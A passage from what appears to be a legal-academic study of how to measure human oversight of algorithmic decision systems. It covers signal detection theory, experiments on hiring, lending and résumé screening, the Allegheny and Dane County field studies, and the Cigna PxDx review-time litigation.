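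Suppose the system labels each of 1,000 claims either "pay" or "investigate", and 100 of the labels are wrong. The caseworker reverses 60 of the wrong labels and 90 of the 900 right ones. Her hit rate is the share of wrong outputs she reverses, and her false-alarm rate is the share of right outputs she reverses:

hit rate = 60/100 = 0.60

false-alarm rate = 90/900 = 0.10

The usual measure of sensitivity is d′ (pronounced "d-prime"). To calculate it, the researcher converts each rate with the function z, which gives the point on a standard bell curve below which that proportion of the curve lies, and subtracts:

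d′ = z(0.60) − z(0.10) ≈ 0.25 − (−1.28) ≈ 1.53

A person who reversed outputs at random would reverse right and wrong ones at equal rates and have a d′ of zero, so this caseworker can tell wrong outputs from right ones to some degree. She catches 60 of the 100 errors, but the total rises to 130 because she leaves 40 in place and creates 90 new ones. Right outputs outnumber wrong ones by nine to one, so even her modest false-alarm rate creates more errors than she corrects. When there are only two possible outputs, reversals reduce the number of errors only if more than half of them are correct, and only 60 of her 150 are.

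The researcher can calculate response bias from the same two rates:

c = −½ × [z(0.60) + z(0.10)] ≈ 0.51

A positive value means the caseworker tends to leave outputs alone, and a negative value means she tends to reverse them. Suppose a new law or a memo from her manager encourages her to override more readily, but she gets no further information, time or training. Her bias might fall to zero while her sensitivity stays the same. She would then catch about 78 of the wrong labels but reverse about 199 of the right ones. The table compares this result with others.

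| Overseer | Wrong outputs reversed (of 100) | Right outputs reversed (of 900) | d′ | Remaining errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | – | 100 |
| The caseworker | 60 | 90 | 1.53 | 130 |
| Same sensitivity, reverses more readily | 78 | 199 | 1.53 | 221 |
| Same sensitivity, fewest possible errors | 25 | 13 | 1.53 | 88 |
| Greater sensitivity, same hit rate | 60 | 9 | 2.58 | 49 |

At her current sensitivity, the caseworker would leave the fewest errors by reversing only the most obviously wrong labels, although she would then miss three quarters of the mistakes. An inspector who took a high override rate, or even a high detection rate, as proof of effective oversight would prefer the overseer who leaves 221 errors. A law that only encourages overriding can therefore do harm. To reduce errors substantially, the office has to improve her sensitivity, for instance by giving her access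 to the payslip that contradicts the score.

The calculation treats all errors as equally serious, which the law may not. If leaving a wrong label in place did three times as much harm as reversing a correct one, the harm would fall from 300 units without the caseworker to 40 × 3 + 90 = 210 with her, and the same 60 catches and 90 false alarms would count as effective oversight. The experiment can measure the two rates, but choosing the weights requires a legal argument about which interests the provision protects.

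The result also depends on how often the system is wrong. If 300 of 1,000 outputs were wrong, an overseer with the same two rates would catch 180 errors and create 70, reducing the total from 300 to 190. Her reversals do more good than harm only if more than one output in seven is wrong. A provider could therefore make oversight harmful by improving its system, even if the overseer kept working in the same way. Overseers may adjust as they learn how reliable a system is, and an experimenter can measure whether they do.

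As Langer, Baum and Schlicker point out, a researcher needs to choose a standard of fairness before applying the theory to unfair outputs. If a score counts as unfair when it would change with the claimant's recorded gender, she can label each score as fair or unfair. If her standard is equal approval rates for men and women, she has to test whether overseers notice a pattern across many files.

The theory also helps compare interfaces, because it can distinguish a screen that improves sensitivity from one that only makes people readier to object. *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* applied it in two online experiments in which people checked information that an AI system had extracted. One experiment varied the information people received beforehand, and the other varied how the screen presented information during the task. Both changes significantly affected how well people detected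 errors. This supports the view that oversight depends partly on the provider's design choices, though checking extracted information is simpler than judging a benefits claim.

### The Joint Research Centre's study of hiring and lending

The largest experiment described here comes from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service. In the 2024 conference paper *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues combined an experiment with interviews and workshops to study whether oversight by professionals prevents discrimination.

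The researchers first needed applicants whose later performance they knew. In February 2023, 528 people in Italy and Germany added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. They also received a loan of 100 experimental currency units, worth €4.30, which grew to 300, and chose how much to pay back. The sums represented job performance, and the repayment represented reliability as a borrower.

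The researchers trained AI models on these results to predict who would do well. The "generic" models used age, education, income, an interview score, gender and nationality. They strongly favoured men and, to a lesser degree, Germans. The "fair" models left out gender and nationality, which made them less accurate. In lending, for example, accuracy fell from about 92 to 85 per cent. The researchers did not test the models on a separate set of applicants, so these figures may be too high.

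The fair models still used age, which the researchers classed as non-sensitive. EU law prohibits age discrimination in employment, so a lawyer might hesitate to call the hiring model fair. The experiment can show how people respond to a system that ignores gender and nationality, but not how they respond to one that complies with discrimination law.

Between June and August 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in the two countries each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. The human resources staff decided whom to hire and the bankers whom to lend to, and their pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed. Before choosing, they stated which characteristics they preferred in an applicant. Of the participants, 460 decided alone, 474 saw advice from a fair model and 477 saw advice from a generic one. Those with AI advice saw a grade for each characteristic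 and an overall grade. The researchers told them whether the model took gender and nationality into account and warned users of the generic model that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

Contrary to the researchers' preregistered prediction, participants did not follow the fair AI more often than the generic one. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, participants chose that applicant about 55 per cent of the time, only slightly more than the 50 per cent expected by chance. This rate did not differ significantly between the two versions. The advice still had some effect, since a better grade made an applicant more likely to be chosen even after the researchers accounted for the applicant's characteristics.

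The Commission's public summaries, both from the EU Policy Lab, give different impressions of this result. *Fair decision-making* (2024) says that overseers "largely ignored AI advice". *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) reports that overseers were just as likely to follow advice whether or not the system was designed to be fair. Both are compatible with the 55 per cent figure, but a reader of the second could easily think that overseers accepted most of the advice they saw.

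Without AI, participants tended to favour women and Germans among otherwise similar applicants. With the fair AI, the gender bias disappeared, but the nationality bias did not. The generic AI moved choices towards men and against Italians, though the two accounts of the study differ slightly on the gender effect. The conference paper describes a change from discrimination against men to discrimination against women. The fuller report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), describes less discrimination against men overall and a reversal among male participants. Neither suggests that the professionals neutralised the system's bias.

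Participants' own preferences also affected their choices, by about as much with either AI as without one. This somewhat eases the fear that prejudiced people could use a fair AI as a neutral baseline from which to discriminate more precisely. It also explains how nationality bias could persist with a system that ignored nationality, since German participants who preferred German applicants could still choose them.

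The professionals' departures from the advice did not improve their results. Applicants hired by professionals who used the generic AI had solved an average of 59.9 sums, compared with 64.8 if the professionals had followed every recommendation. Those who decided alone hired applicants with an average of 59.1, no better than choosing at random. If the professionals had mainly rejected the bad recommendations, their results would have been better than the AI's. But following the generic AI would also have meant favouring men and Germans, so an overseer in this experiment could earn more by discriminating, and a study that measured only accuracy would have counted that as good oversight.

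### What the interviews added

Gaudeul and colleagues used an explanatory sequential design, in which researchers collect quantitative data first and then use interviews to help explain them. In hour-long interviews, thirteen volunteers from the experiment thought aloud while choosing between applicants. Seven people joined follow-up workshops, and the researchers held separate workshops with experts on fair AI and with Commission policymakers.

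The interviewees often saw themselves as representing their employer. Some would accept a discriminatory recommendation if it matched company strategy, and one remarked, "A bank is there to make money, not to help people." They believed they could judge individual circumstances better than an AI, especially in interviews, but they wanted clearer guidance on when to override it and feedback on how their decisions turned out. These answers suggest a possible cause that the experiment did not vary, which is that the professionals had the power to reject biased advice but did not believe it was their job to do so.

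The interviews also showed that some participants mistakenly thought the AI considered each characteristic separately and missed the connections between them. In the fuller report, Gaudeul and colleagues attribute this belief partly to their own display, which was meant to help overseers by breaking down complex predictions into simple grades for each characteristic.

Interviews with thirteen volunteers cannot show how common these attitudes are, and everyone who attended the follow-up workshops for professionals worked in Italy. Participants' accounts of their own behaviour may also be unreliable. In the experiment, people who reported relying on the AI were no more likely to follow it, and users of the generic AI and users of the fair AI rated their systems equally fair. If people are so poor at judging how much they rely on AI, the reasons they give in interviews may also be wrong. The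 interviews are more useful for suggesting what to test next than for establishing why participants chose as they did. A follow-up experiment could, for instance, give half the participants a clear instruction from their employer to override discriminatory recommendations.

### People who followed biased advice closely

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) found in *No Thoughts Just AI* that participants followed biased advice much more closely. They recruited people in the United States through an online platform and asked them to screen résumés for 16 occupations, half high-paid and half low-paid. After exclusions, their data covered 528 participants and 1,526 screening tasks. In HRD's trade-press article *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, the senior author Aylin Caliskan explains that privacy concerns make access to real hiring data "almost impossible", whereas an experiment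 let the team control the conditions.

In each task, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three candidates. Two candidates were White and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the participant's group. These four were about equally qualified. The fifth was clearly unqualified and was included to check that participants were paying attention. Anyone who passed the check therefore chose either two White candidates and one non-White candidate, or one White candidate and two non-White candidates.

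Every participant first completed a task without AI, then three tasks with simulated AI advice in random order. The advice was balanced in one task, moderately biased in another and severely biased in the third. The researchers based the moderate bias on how three real language models had ranked résumés. Under severe bias, the simulated AI recommended everyone from one group and nobody from the other. The table gives the results for high-paid jobs.

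| AI advice | Advice favouring White candidates | Participants choosing mostly White candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias towards White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias towards other candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias towards other candidates | 0% | 9% |

With moderate bias, participants' choices were statistically indistinguishable from the AI's. With severe bias, they followed the AI slightly less closely, but its advice still moved their choices by about 40 percentage points in either direction. When severe bias affected recommendations for low-paid jobs, 85 per cent of participants chose mostly White candidates if the AI always favoured them, compared with 14 per cent if it never did. A low opinion of the AI offered limited protection. Among people who called its recommendations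 poor, severe bias against White candidates for high-paid jobs reduced the preference for them by about 45 percentage points.

These effects are large, but they do not measure how well people detect errors. The four candidates were equally qualified, so any choice was defensible, and a participant who saw no difference between two résumés could sensibly follow the AI's recommendation. Doing so did not make a good hire less likely. The harm appears only across many decisions, when ties are repeatedly broken in favour of the same group. Detecting it is a task for what Gaube and colleagues call systemic oversight.

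Participants also completed an implicit association test, a sorting task meant to reveal unconscious associations, in this case between race and social status. Some took it before the hiring tasks and others after. HRD reported that bias dropped by 13 per cent when the test came first, but the evidence is weaker than this suggests. Wilson and colleagues found that the order's effect depended on whether the jobs were high-paid or low-paid, but none of the direct comparisons between individual conditions was statistically significant. An employer should not rely on such a test to satisfy a legal duty without a further experiment.

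The task without AI always came first, so practice or tiredness could explain part of the difference between it and the later tasks. However, the balanced task came in random order with the biased ones and produced a similar contrast. The researchers also excluded about 15 per cent of the tasks because participants had chosen the unqualified candidate. This is reasonable in a laboratory, but an employer cannot discard the decisions of inattentive staff.

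Any of several differences could help explain why the American participants followed the AI so closely when the European professionals barely did. The American participants faced near-identical candidates, had a short deadline and received no warning about bias. The Europeans worked in the relevant professions, were paid for good choices, knew how their AI treated gender and nationality, and chose between applicants who differed in visible ways. To find out which of these differences matter, a researcher would have to vary them separately within one experiment. Until then, neither 55 per cent nor 90 per cent is a general estimate of how often overseers follow an AI.

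### Uptake against accuracy

In *Putting a Human in the Loop*, published on Oxford Law Blogs, Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova describe an earlier experiment that tested the power to intervene itself. In autumn 2021, 292 students at ETH Zurich, a Swiss technical university, predicted how well other people had done in a mathematics test, based on short profiles. They could take an estimate from a statistical model or from another person. The researchers had chosen human estimates that matched the model's almost exactly, so better advice could not explain a preference for either source.

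When the students had to accept the estimate as it stood, they chose the model 66 per cent of the time. When they could adjust it, that share rose by 7 percentage points, and they felt more confident in their predictions. But their adjustments made the predictions less accurate. Overseers who serve as an emergency brake should intervene most on large errors, but the students were less likely to adjust estimates with large errors than those with small ones, and when they did correct a large error, they tended to change the estimate by less.

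Giving people the power to intervene may make an organisation's staff more willing to use a system without improving the organisation's decisions, an effect that a study of errors alone would miss. If a legal requirement of oversight had the same effect, it would expose more people to the system's mistakes. However, the students had only short profiles to go on, so they had little basis for spotting a bad estimate. A caseworker with a claimant's full file might do better, and Sele and Chugunova expect the trade-off to depend on the overseer's expertise, the system's reliability and the information available.

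### Varying the duty and the liability

None of these three experiments varied what the law required of the overseer or what she was accountable for. Older research on automation suggests that such differences could matter. In 2000, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick reported that students in a flight simulation made fewer errors of omission and commission when they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Accountability to an experimenter is much milder than legal liability, and the students were monitoring instruments, but the design is easy to adapt.

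A researcher could randomly assign caseworkers to four groups. One group would answer for every wrong score it accepted, one would have to justify every override, one would have both duties, and one would have neither. Based on signal detection theory, answering for accepted errors should make caseworkers readier to reverse scores, while having to justify overrides should make them more reluctant, as Sterz and colleagues feared. Either change could leave their sensitivity (d′), the ability to tell wrong scores from right ones, unchanged. If answering for accepted errors also led caseworkers to read the files more closely, their d′ would rise, and the case for imposing that duty would be stronger.

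Liability is difficult to reproduce in an experiment. No university can make its participants liable to real claimants, so researchers might deduct money for mistakes or require participants to defend their decisions in front of a supervisor. A €2 deduction imitates the financial side of liability but not the fear of losing a job or appearing in court. The wording of a duty is easier to reproduce. Researchers could give one group the text of Article 14 on awareness of automation bias and another group a specific instruction to check the income figure before accepting a score. The comparison would show whether a general duty changes behaviour or people need to be told what to do.

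### What experiments leave out

Decisions made in the laboratory have small consequences. In the Joint Research Centre's study, the professionals' choices affected real payments, but these averaged about €6 or less, and no one suffered hardship because an overseer accepted a bad score. Real stakes might make people more careful, or they might make them defer to the system so that they have a justification if a decision goes wrong. These two possibilities have opposite implications for the law, and an experiment with such small payments cannot show which is correct.

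Participants also usually decide alone. The caseworker can ask a colleague about an odd score, but she also knows which of her colleagues' overrides have annoyed the manager. The professionals whom Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed repeatedly mentioned their employers, but the experiment had no employer in it. Its results may therefore understate both how much people follow the system when their organisation wants them to and how much they resist bias when their organisation expects them to.

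Fatigue and habit take longer to develop than most experiments last. Wilson and colleagues paid people for about 25 minutes' work. A caseworker who checks scores carefully for 25 minutes may stop doing so after six months in which nearly all the scores were right. She may also get better at checking as she learns which kinds of claim the system handles badly. A researcher can bring the same people back every month, but those who keep returning will probably be more conscientious than those who drop out.

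The hardest problem is that good systems rarely make errors. To obtain enough data in one session, experimenters make a large share of the outputs wrong, and people who meet frequent errors learn to look for them. In a 2005 experiment by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images for particular objects missed 7 per cent of them when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did. A caseworker who catches 60 per cent of wrong scores in a test with many errors may therefore catch far fewer at work. Researchers could make errors as rare in the test as they are at work, but if one score in 1,000 were wrong, they would need about 50,000 decisions to observe how overseers handled 50 errors.

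## Records of what overseers do in deployed systems

A busy benefits office may make 50,000 decisions a year, far more than most experimenters could collect. Its computers record many details of those decisions as staff make them. The records cover real claims handled by tired staff with a manager nearby, conditions that are hard to reproduce in a laboratory. However, researchers did not plant the errors, so they usually start without knowing which of the system's outputs were wrong.

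### What the records contain and who can see them

For each claim, a researcher would want to know what the system recommended, what the caseworker decided, how long she took and what happened afterwards. The first three may be in the system's logs. The outcome, such as a successful appeal, is more likely to be in administrative data, the records an organisation keeps to run its services. The researcher then has to match the two sets of records by case number. Some relevant actions will appear in neither source, such as asking a colleague about an odd score or reading the paper file before opening the electronic one.

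The AI Act's duty to keep logs gives researchers no right to see them. Lawyers and researchers can try three main routes.

An organisation can voluntarily share its case records under a research agreement. This can provide the most detailed data, but the organisation chooses what to share, and organisations that agree may have less to hide than those that refuse.

Freedom of information laws are useful for requesting monthly override totals from public bodies, or their written instructions on when to override. Public bodies often withhold records that would identify claimants, and these laws generally do not cover private companies.

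Disclosure (called discovery in the United States) requires each side in a lawsuit to hand over relevant documents, including ones a company would not volunteer. In a lawsuit over how the American health insurer Cigna reviews claims, the company had produced nearly 2.1 million pages by August 2026, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). Its witnesses also testified under oath. But the parties had agreed whose files to search and which search terms to use, so the documents are not a neutral sample of the company's work. Outside researchers may see only the part that reaches the public court file.

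### Why an override rate proves little

Suppose two offices each process 10,000 claims, and the caseworkers in each override 300 of the system's outputs. In the first office, the system makes 300 errors and the caseworkers catch all of them. In the second, it makes 1,500 errors and the caseworkers override outputs at random. Since 15 per cent of the second office's outputs are wrong, about 45 of its 300 overrides correct an error, and the other 255 or so turn a correct output into a wrong one.

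| | First office | Second office |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Wrong outputs | 300 | 1,500 |
| Overrides | 300 | 300 |
| Override rate | 3% | 3% |
| Errors corrected | 300 | 45 |
| Correct outputs spoiled | 0 | 255 |
| Errors remaining | 0 | 1,710 |

The second office would have made 210 fewer errors if its caseworkers had never intervened. An inspector who saw only the 3 per cent override rate could not tell the offices apart, and a law that set a minimum rate would treat them alike.

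Independent re-review would distinguish the two offices. Experienced reviewers decide a random sample of the claims again, without knowing the score or the first decision. If they examined 100 overrides from each office, they would find about 100 justified in the first and about 15 in the second. They also need to examine outputs that the caseworkers accepted. Of 100 such outputs from each office, none would be wrong in the first and about 15 would be wrong in the second. Re-review is slow. It is also only as reliable as the reviewers' judgement, so it helps to have two of them decide each claim and to report how often they agree.

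Researchers can get an answer faster by seeding errors. If they slipped 100 wrong scores into the ordinary workload, the first office would catch nearly all of them and the second about three. In live work, someone must intercept the seeded errors that staff miss, so that no claimant loses money.

Outcomes can also reveal errors if enough of them become known, but appeals are a poor source when few people appeal. According to federal data reported by PBS, American health insurers issued more than 49 million denials in 2021, and customers appealed about 0.2 per cent of them. An insurer could therefore cite its small number of successful appeals as evidence of accuracy even if many of its denials were wrong.

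Finally, a researcher can compare overseers. Suppose the office allocates claims at random, and one caseworker overrides 1 per cent of outputs while another overrides 6 per cent. If the second caseworker's claims turn out better, her extra overrides probably helped. The comparison fails if managers give the hardest claims to the most experienced staff, because the two caseworkers would then be deciding different kinds of claim.

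### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

Occasionally a system fails in a way that lets researchers identify its errors afterwards. This happened in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers at a child-welfare hotline decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county introduced a tool that used the family's administrative records to score each report from 1 to 20. The tool labelled a report a "mandatory screen-in" if the predicted risk that a child would be removed from home was high enough, and a worker then needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

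Staff later discovered that a technical fault had miscalculated some of the inputs, often returning zero where a family had a record, so the screen had displayed wrong scores for some reports. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) worked with the county to compare the displayed scores with those the model should have produced. They analysed 11,802 reports in which the worker had a choice.

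The workers did use the tool. They investigated about 45 per cent of reports both before and after its introduction, but they chose different ones. Among reports whose correct score met the mandatory standard, the share they investigated rose from 58 to 71 per cent. The overall rate alone would not have shown this change.

They also departed from the tool more often when it was wrong. They investigated 66 per cent of all reports that the screen labelled mandatory, but only 57 per cent of those it had labelled wrongly. The 66 per cent includes the wrongly labelled reports, so the gap between correctly and wrongly labelled reports was somewhat wider than nine percentage points.

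The difference was larger when the displayed score was too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose risk the tool had underestimated, compared with around 30 per cent of the rest. More than half of the investigated reports with underestimated risk led the agency to provide services to the family, compared with 15 per cent of the other investigated reports.

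These results count against the idea that overseers always follow what the screen displays, but they do not establish that the workers recognised which scores were faulty. A worker who paid little attention to the score and relied on the call and the family's records would also have tended to agree with the correct score, because the worker's judgement and the correct score depend partly on the same facts. The correct score was only a prediction, and most of the errors were mild. Workers still investigated more than half of the families whom the tool had wrongly labelled mandatory.

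De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the workers did as well as they did because they could still open the underlying records, which were often right when the tool's inputs were wrong, and because they had learned the job before the tool existed. Either condition could change. For example, a caseworker who joins the benefits office in 2027 may never have decided a claim without a score. The Allegheny data end in December 2017, so they cannot show whether newer staff would have corrected the tool as often.

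The fault also shows why logs have to preserve the output as it appeared on the screen. The researchers could recalculate what the score should have been, but they could not reproduce the fault to see what wrong score it would have displayed for earlier reports. An organisation that keeps only its current data and model may not be able to establish what its overseers saw.

### The missing-outcome problem

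In criminal courts, a judge's decision can prevent anyone from learning whether it was right. If a judge releases a defendant who then fails to appear in court, the mistake is visible, but nobody finds out whether a detained defendant would have appeared. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. It also affects benefits offices, where an investigation may reveal that a flagged claim was honest, but nobody investigates most of the claims that the office pays without question.

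Ignoring the missing outcomes can make a strict overseer appear accurate. A judge who released only the ten safest defendants out of 100 might see all ten return to court, but 70 of the 90 who were detained might also have returned if released.

A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, offers a partial solution. At a first hearing there, the judge chooses between a signature bond, which lets the defendant go without paying a deposit, and cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment, a simple algorithm based on age and criminal history, estimates the risks that the defendant will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A formula turns these estimates into a recommendation. The researchers randomly selected the hearings in which the judge received the assessment.

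Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) explain in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* how this design allows a comparison. Suppose judges hear 1,000 cases without the recommendation and another 1,000 with it. Without it, they give 700 people a signature bond, of whom 560 return to court and 140 do not. With it, they give 720 people a bond of this kind, of whom 590 return and 130 do not.

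Nobody knows how many of the 1,000 people in each group would have returned if everyone had received a signature bond. Call that number *N*. Because the assignment was random, *N* should be about the same in both groups. The people who received cash bail unnecessarily are those who would have returned but did not get a signature bond. There are *N* − 560 of them in the first group and *N* − 590 in the second. Adding the people who were released and missed court gives the total errors:

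without the recommendation: (*N* − 560) + 140 = *N* − 420

with the recommendation: (*N* − 590) + 130 = *N* − 460

The recommendation therefore prevented 40 errors per 1,000 cases, whatever *N* is. The researcher learns how much the number of errors changed, but not how many errors the judges made in total. The method also assumes that the recommendation affects the defendant's behaviour only through the judge's decision. If the judge told defendants that a computer had rated them dangerous, and this changed how they behaved, the calculation would be invalid.

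In the trial, the recommendation did not significantly reduce errors and barely changed judges' decisions. Ben-Michael and colleagues' interim data cover 1,891 cases. Judges' decisions matched the recommendation in 75.5 per cent of cases when they received it, and matched what it would have been in 69.9 per cent when they did not. The difference was 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0. Most of the agreement would therefore have occurred anyway, though an auditor who had only the first figure might attribute all of it to judges following the algorithm. Any study of override rates needs the same baseline for how often the overseer would agree with the system without seeing its output.

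The trial had no group in which the algorithm decided alone, because a judge had to make every decision. When the judges are compared with the algorithm alone, the missing outcomes do not cancel out completely, so the researchers could calculate only a range within which the difference must lie. That range was enough to conclude that following the recommendation automatically would have produced more errors than the judges made, whether or not they had the recommendation, when the outcome was failure to appear or new violent crime. This was mainly because the algorithm recommended cash bail for too many people who would have caused no trouble. Replacing the judges with a large language model also gave worse results.

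The comparison with the algorithm alone is more relevant to Article 14 of the AI Act, and on this evidence the judges reduced errors. This conclusion depends on treating unnecessary cash bail as at least as serious as a missed hearing or a new crime. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), an earlier analysis of preliminary data from the trial, suggested that the recommendations were too severe unless the county considered misconduct sufficiently serious.

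### Comparing judges who override

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2025), another study of bail decisions, gives a much less favourable view of human judgement. It examined judges' overrides of an algorithm's recommendations in an American city, using data that begin in October 2016. It found that 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of their overrides were no better than random. These judges resemble the second office in the example above. The other 10 per cent were both more accurate and fairer than the algorithm.

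The researchers could not randomise the recommendations, so they used differences between judges to address the missing outcomes. If two judges receive similar defendants, but one releases 60 per cent and the other 80 per cent, the second judge's results contain information about people whom the first would have detained. This method requires more assumptions than a randomised trial, because the defendants must be similar and the researchers still have to estimate what would have happened to people whom even lenient judges detained.

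The two studies contradict each other less than they seem to. The Dane County researchers assessed all the judges' decisions together, whereas Angelova and colleagues focused on overrides judge by judge. The places and algorithms also differed, and a judge has more opportunities to improve on a severe algorithm by being lenient than on a better-calibrated one. Neither result is therefore a general estimate of whether human overseers improve on algorithms. The variation between judges may be more useful for the law than the average, since a court system that knew which judges overrode well could study what they did differently.

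Override rates can also change under public scrutiny without any apparent improvement in decisions. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their behaviour returned to normal shortly afterwards, and the rate of misconduct before trial changed little.

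The form of a system's output also affects overseers' decisions. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright used a natural experiment in which bail judges received explicit recommendations in some cases but not others. McKay (2025) reports in *Who decides?* that the judges, who were in Kentucky, changed their decisions even when the algorithm's predictions did not change. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in marginal cases. Albright's results are consistent with the idea that a recommendation changes the consequences a judge faces for a decision, perhaps because she can point to it if a released defendant commits a crime. In the benefits office, showing caseworkers the word "refuse" instead of a numerical score could therefore change the override rate, even if the underlying score and the caseworkers stayed the same.

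Most of this field evidence is now dated because it concerns simple statistical scores, largely from the 2010s. None of the people studied supervised a system that writes its own explanations or carries out tasks by itself. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in judicial decisions, concludes that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. It also finds substantial gaps in knowledge about how judges respond to AI advice and how their responses vary.

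### Seconds per claim: the Cigna records

Researchers can use time stamps to question more directly whether oversight took place. In March 2023, ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, published an investigation of a Cigna system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". The system compares the treatment on a claim with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna accepts that treatment, and sends claims that do not match to one of the company's doctors for denial. Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

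The number of claims supports a similar inference without relying on the timer. According to an internal spreadsheet, one doctor rejected 121,000 claims in those two months. Even if she had done nothing else for 40 eight-hour days, she would have had less than ten seconds for each claim. A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time".

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete, and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. In the parties' *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), it stated that the 1.2-second average was inaccurate and would not support the plaintiffs' case even if it were right. It said doctors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information, and could rely on policies that others had already based on medical evidence. In its answer to the complaint,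 Cigna (2025) also denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". Whether PxDx would count as AI under the EU's Act is doubtful, but the evidential question would be the same for a more sophisticated system.

The patients who sued Cigna in July 2023 argue that their health plans promised a decision by a medical director. In March 2025 the US District Court for the Eastern District of California allowed part of the case to continue (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, 2025). Courthouse News quotes the judge as rejecting Cigna's view that an algorithm could decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He held that this reading conflicted with the plain language of the plan. A court deciding whether to dismiss a claim generally assumes that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true, so the judge did not find that the doctors had worked as alleged.

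Cigna's records also helped the company. One of its medical officers stated that every PxDx denial produced a separate letter, and that no such letters existed for three of the plaintiffs. The plaintiffs had no contrary evidence, so these three lost their claims about the use of PxDx. They had alleged that Cigna routinely failed to disclose its use of the system, but at that stage only Cigna had the records that could have supported or refuted this allegation.

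The litigation is still far from a final judgment. On 30 October 2026 the plaintiffs asked the court to approve a class of three million people, as Hoff (2026) reports in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*. The trial is currently scheduled for 30 November 2027.

### What a short review time can establish

A reliable record of a 1.2-second review can show that the reviewer did not properly examine a medical file, because nobody can open one, read it and weigh it against a policy in that time. If a statute or contract requires an individual examination of the file, the record is strong evidence of a breach. It would be similarly strong evidence under California's rules on automated decisions, which require the human reviewer to analyse the output along with any other relevant information. The former California insurance commissioner Dave Jones told ProPublica that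 it was hard to imagine a review of only seconds complying with the state's requirement for a "thorough, fair and objective investigation".

The same record does not show that the denials were wrong. If a plan covers a blood test only for certain diagnoses and the claim lists a different one, a careful doctor might also deny it after ten minutes of review. ProPublica describes one patient whose denial an independent doctor overturned, but estimating the error rate would require re-reviewing a random sample of the 300,000 denials. The error rate matters for Article 14 because a test based on risk reduction depends on the errors that a longer review would have prevented.

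Average review time can also mislead. A benefits caseworker who averages 40 seconds per file might spend 40 seconds on every file, or 10 seconds on each of 90 simple files and more than five minutes on each of the 10 difficult ones. The second pattern could be sensible. A doctor might study the rule behind a batch of denials before the timer starts, then approve the whole batch with one click. Researchers therefore need the time for each case, a clear account of when the timer starts and stops, and a record of which documents the reviewer opened.

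Long review times prove even less, because a file can stay open while the caseworker answers the telephone. If inspectors set a minimum time, staff could comply by waiting before they click.

Time stamps also don't show why a reviewer was fast. Managed Healthcare Executive reports that Debbie Day, a former Cigna medical director, described a dashboard that logged how long doctors took, and said that speed influenced raises and bonuses. Cigna said it did not use the scores to track individual doctors. If Day is right, the short times are evidence about the employer's incentives as much as about the doctors' diligence. That would matter under a duty to support overseers, such as the one in Article 26.

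## Interviews, observation and fieldwork in organisations

To find out why the caseworker accepted a score after four seconds, researchers can interview her, watch her work and read her instructions. Suppose office policy requires a full review of every file, she says she reviews the difficult ones, and an observer sees her open a file only when the score surprises her. Each source alone would give a misleading picture of how the office reviews files.

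### What organisational research predicts

In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations often adopt formal structures because lawmakers, professions and the public expect them, whether or not the structures help with the work. When a structure would get in the way, organisations separate it from what staff do every day, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. Managers keep the official procedures, let staff rely on informal arrangements, and avoid inspecting the results too closely. They may do this in good faith, assuming that trained people are doing their jobs.

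If this argument is right, a benefits office with an oversight policy would have a named overseer, a training certificate and a written override procedure, but its caseworkers would handle files much as they did before. The manager would know how many staff completed the training but not how many wrong scores they caught. A researcher can ask for both figures. If the office regularly re-reviews accepted scores and adjusts caseloads in response, the prediction fails.

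The American sociologist Lauren Edelman developed the idea of symbolic compliance from research on civil rights law. In *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992), she used a survey of 346 organisations to study how employers responded to laws that banned discrimination but said little about how to comply. Many created equal-opportunity offices and special rules that signalled their commitment. Edelman recognised that these measures could do more than signal commitment, because an equal-opportunity officer could use the position to press for real change.

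Edelman also argued that employers' responses gradually shape what courts accept as compliance. In *When Organizations Rule* (2011), she and her colleagues examined 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999. Over that period, judges increasingly deferred to structures such as grievance procedures without checking whether they worked.

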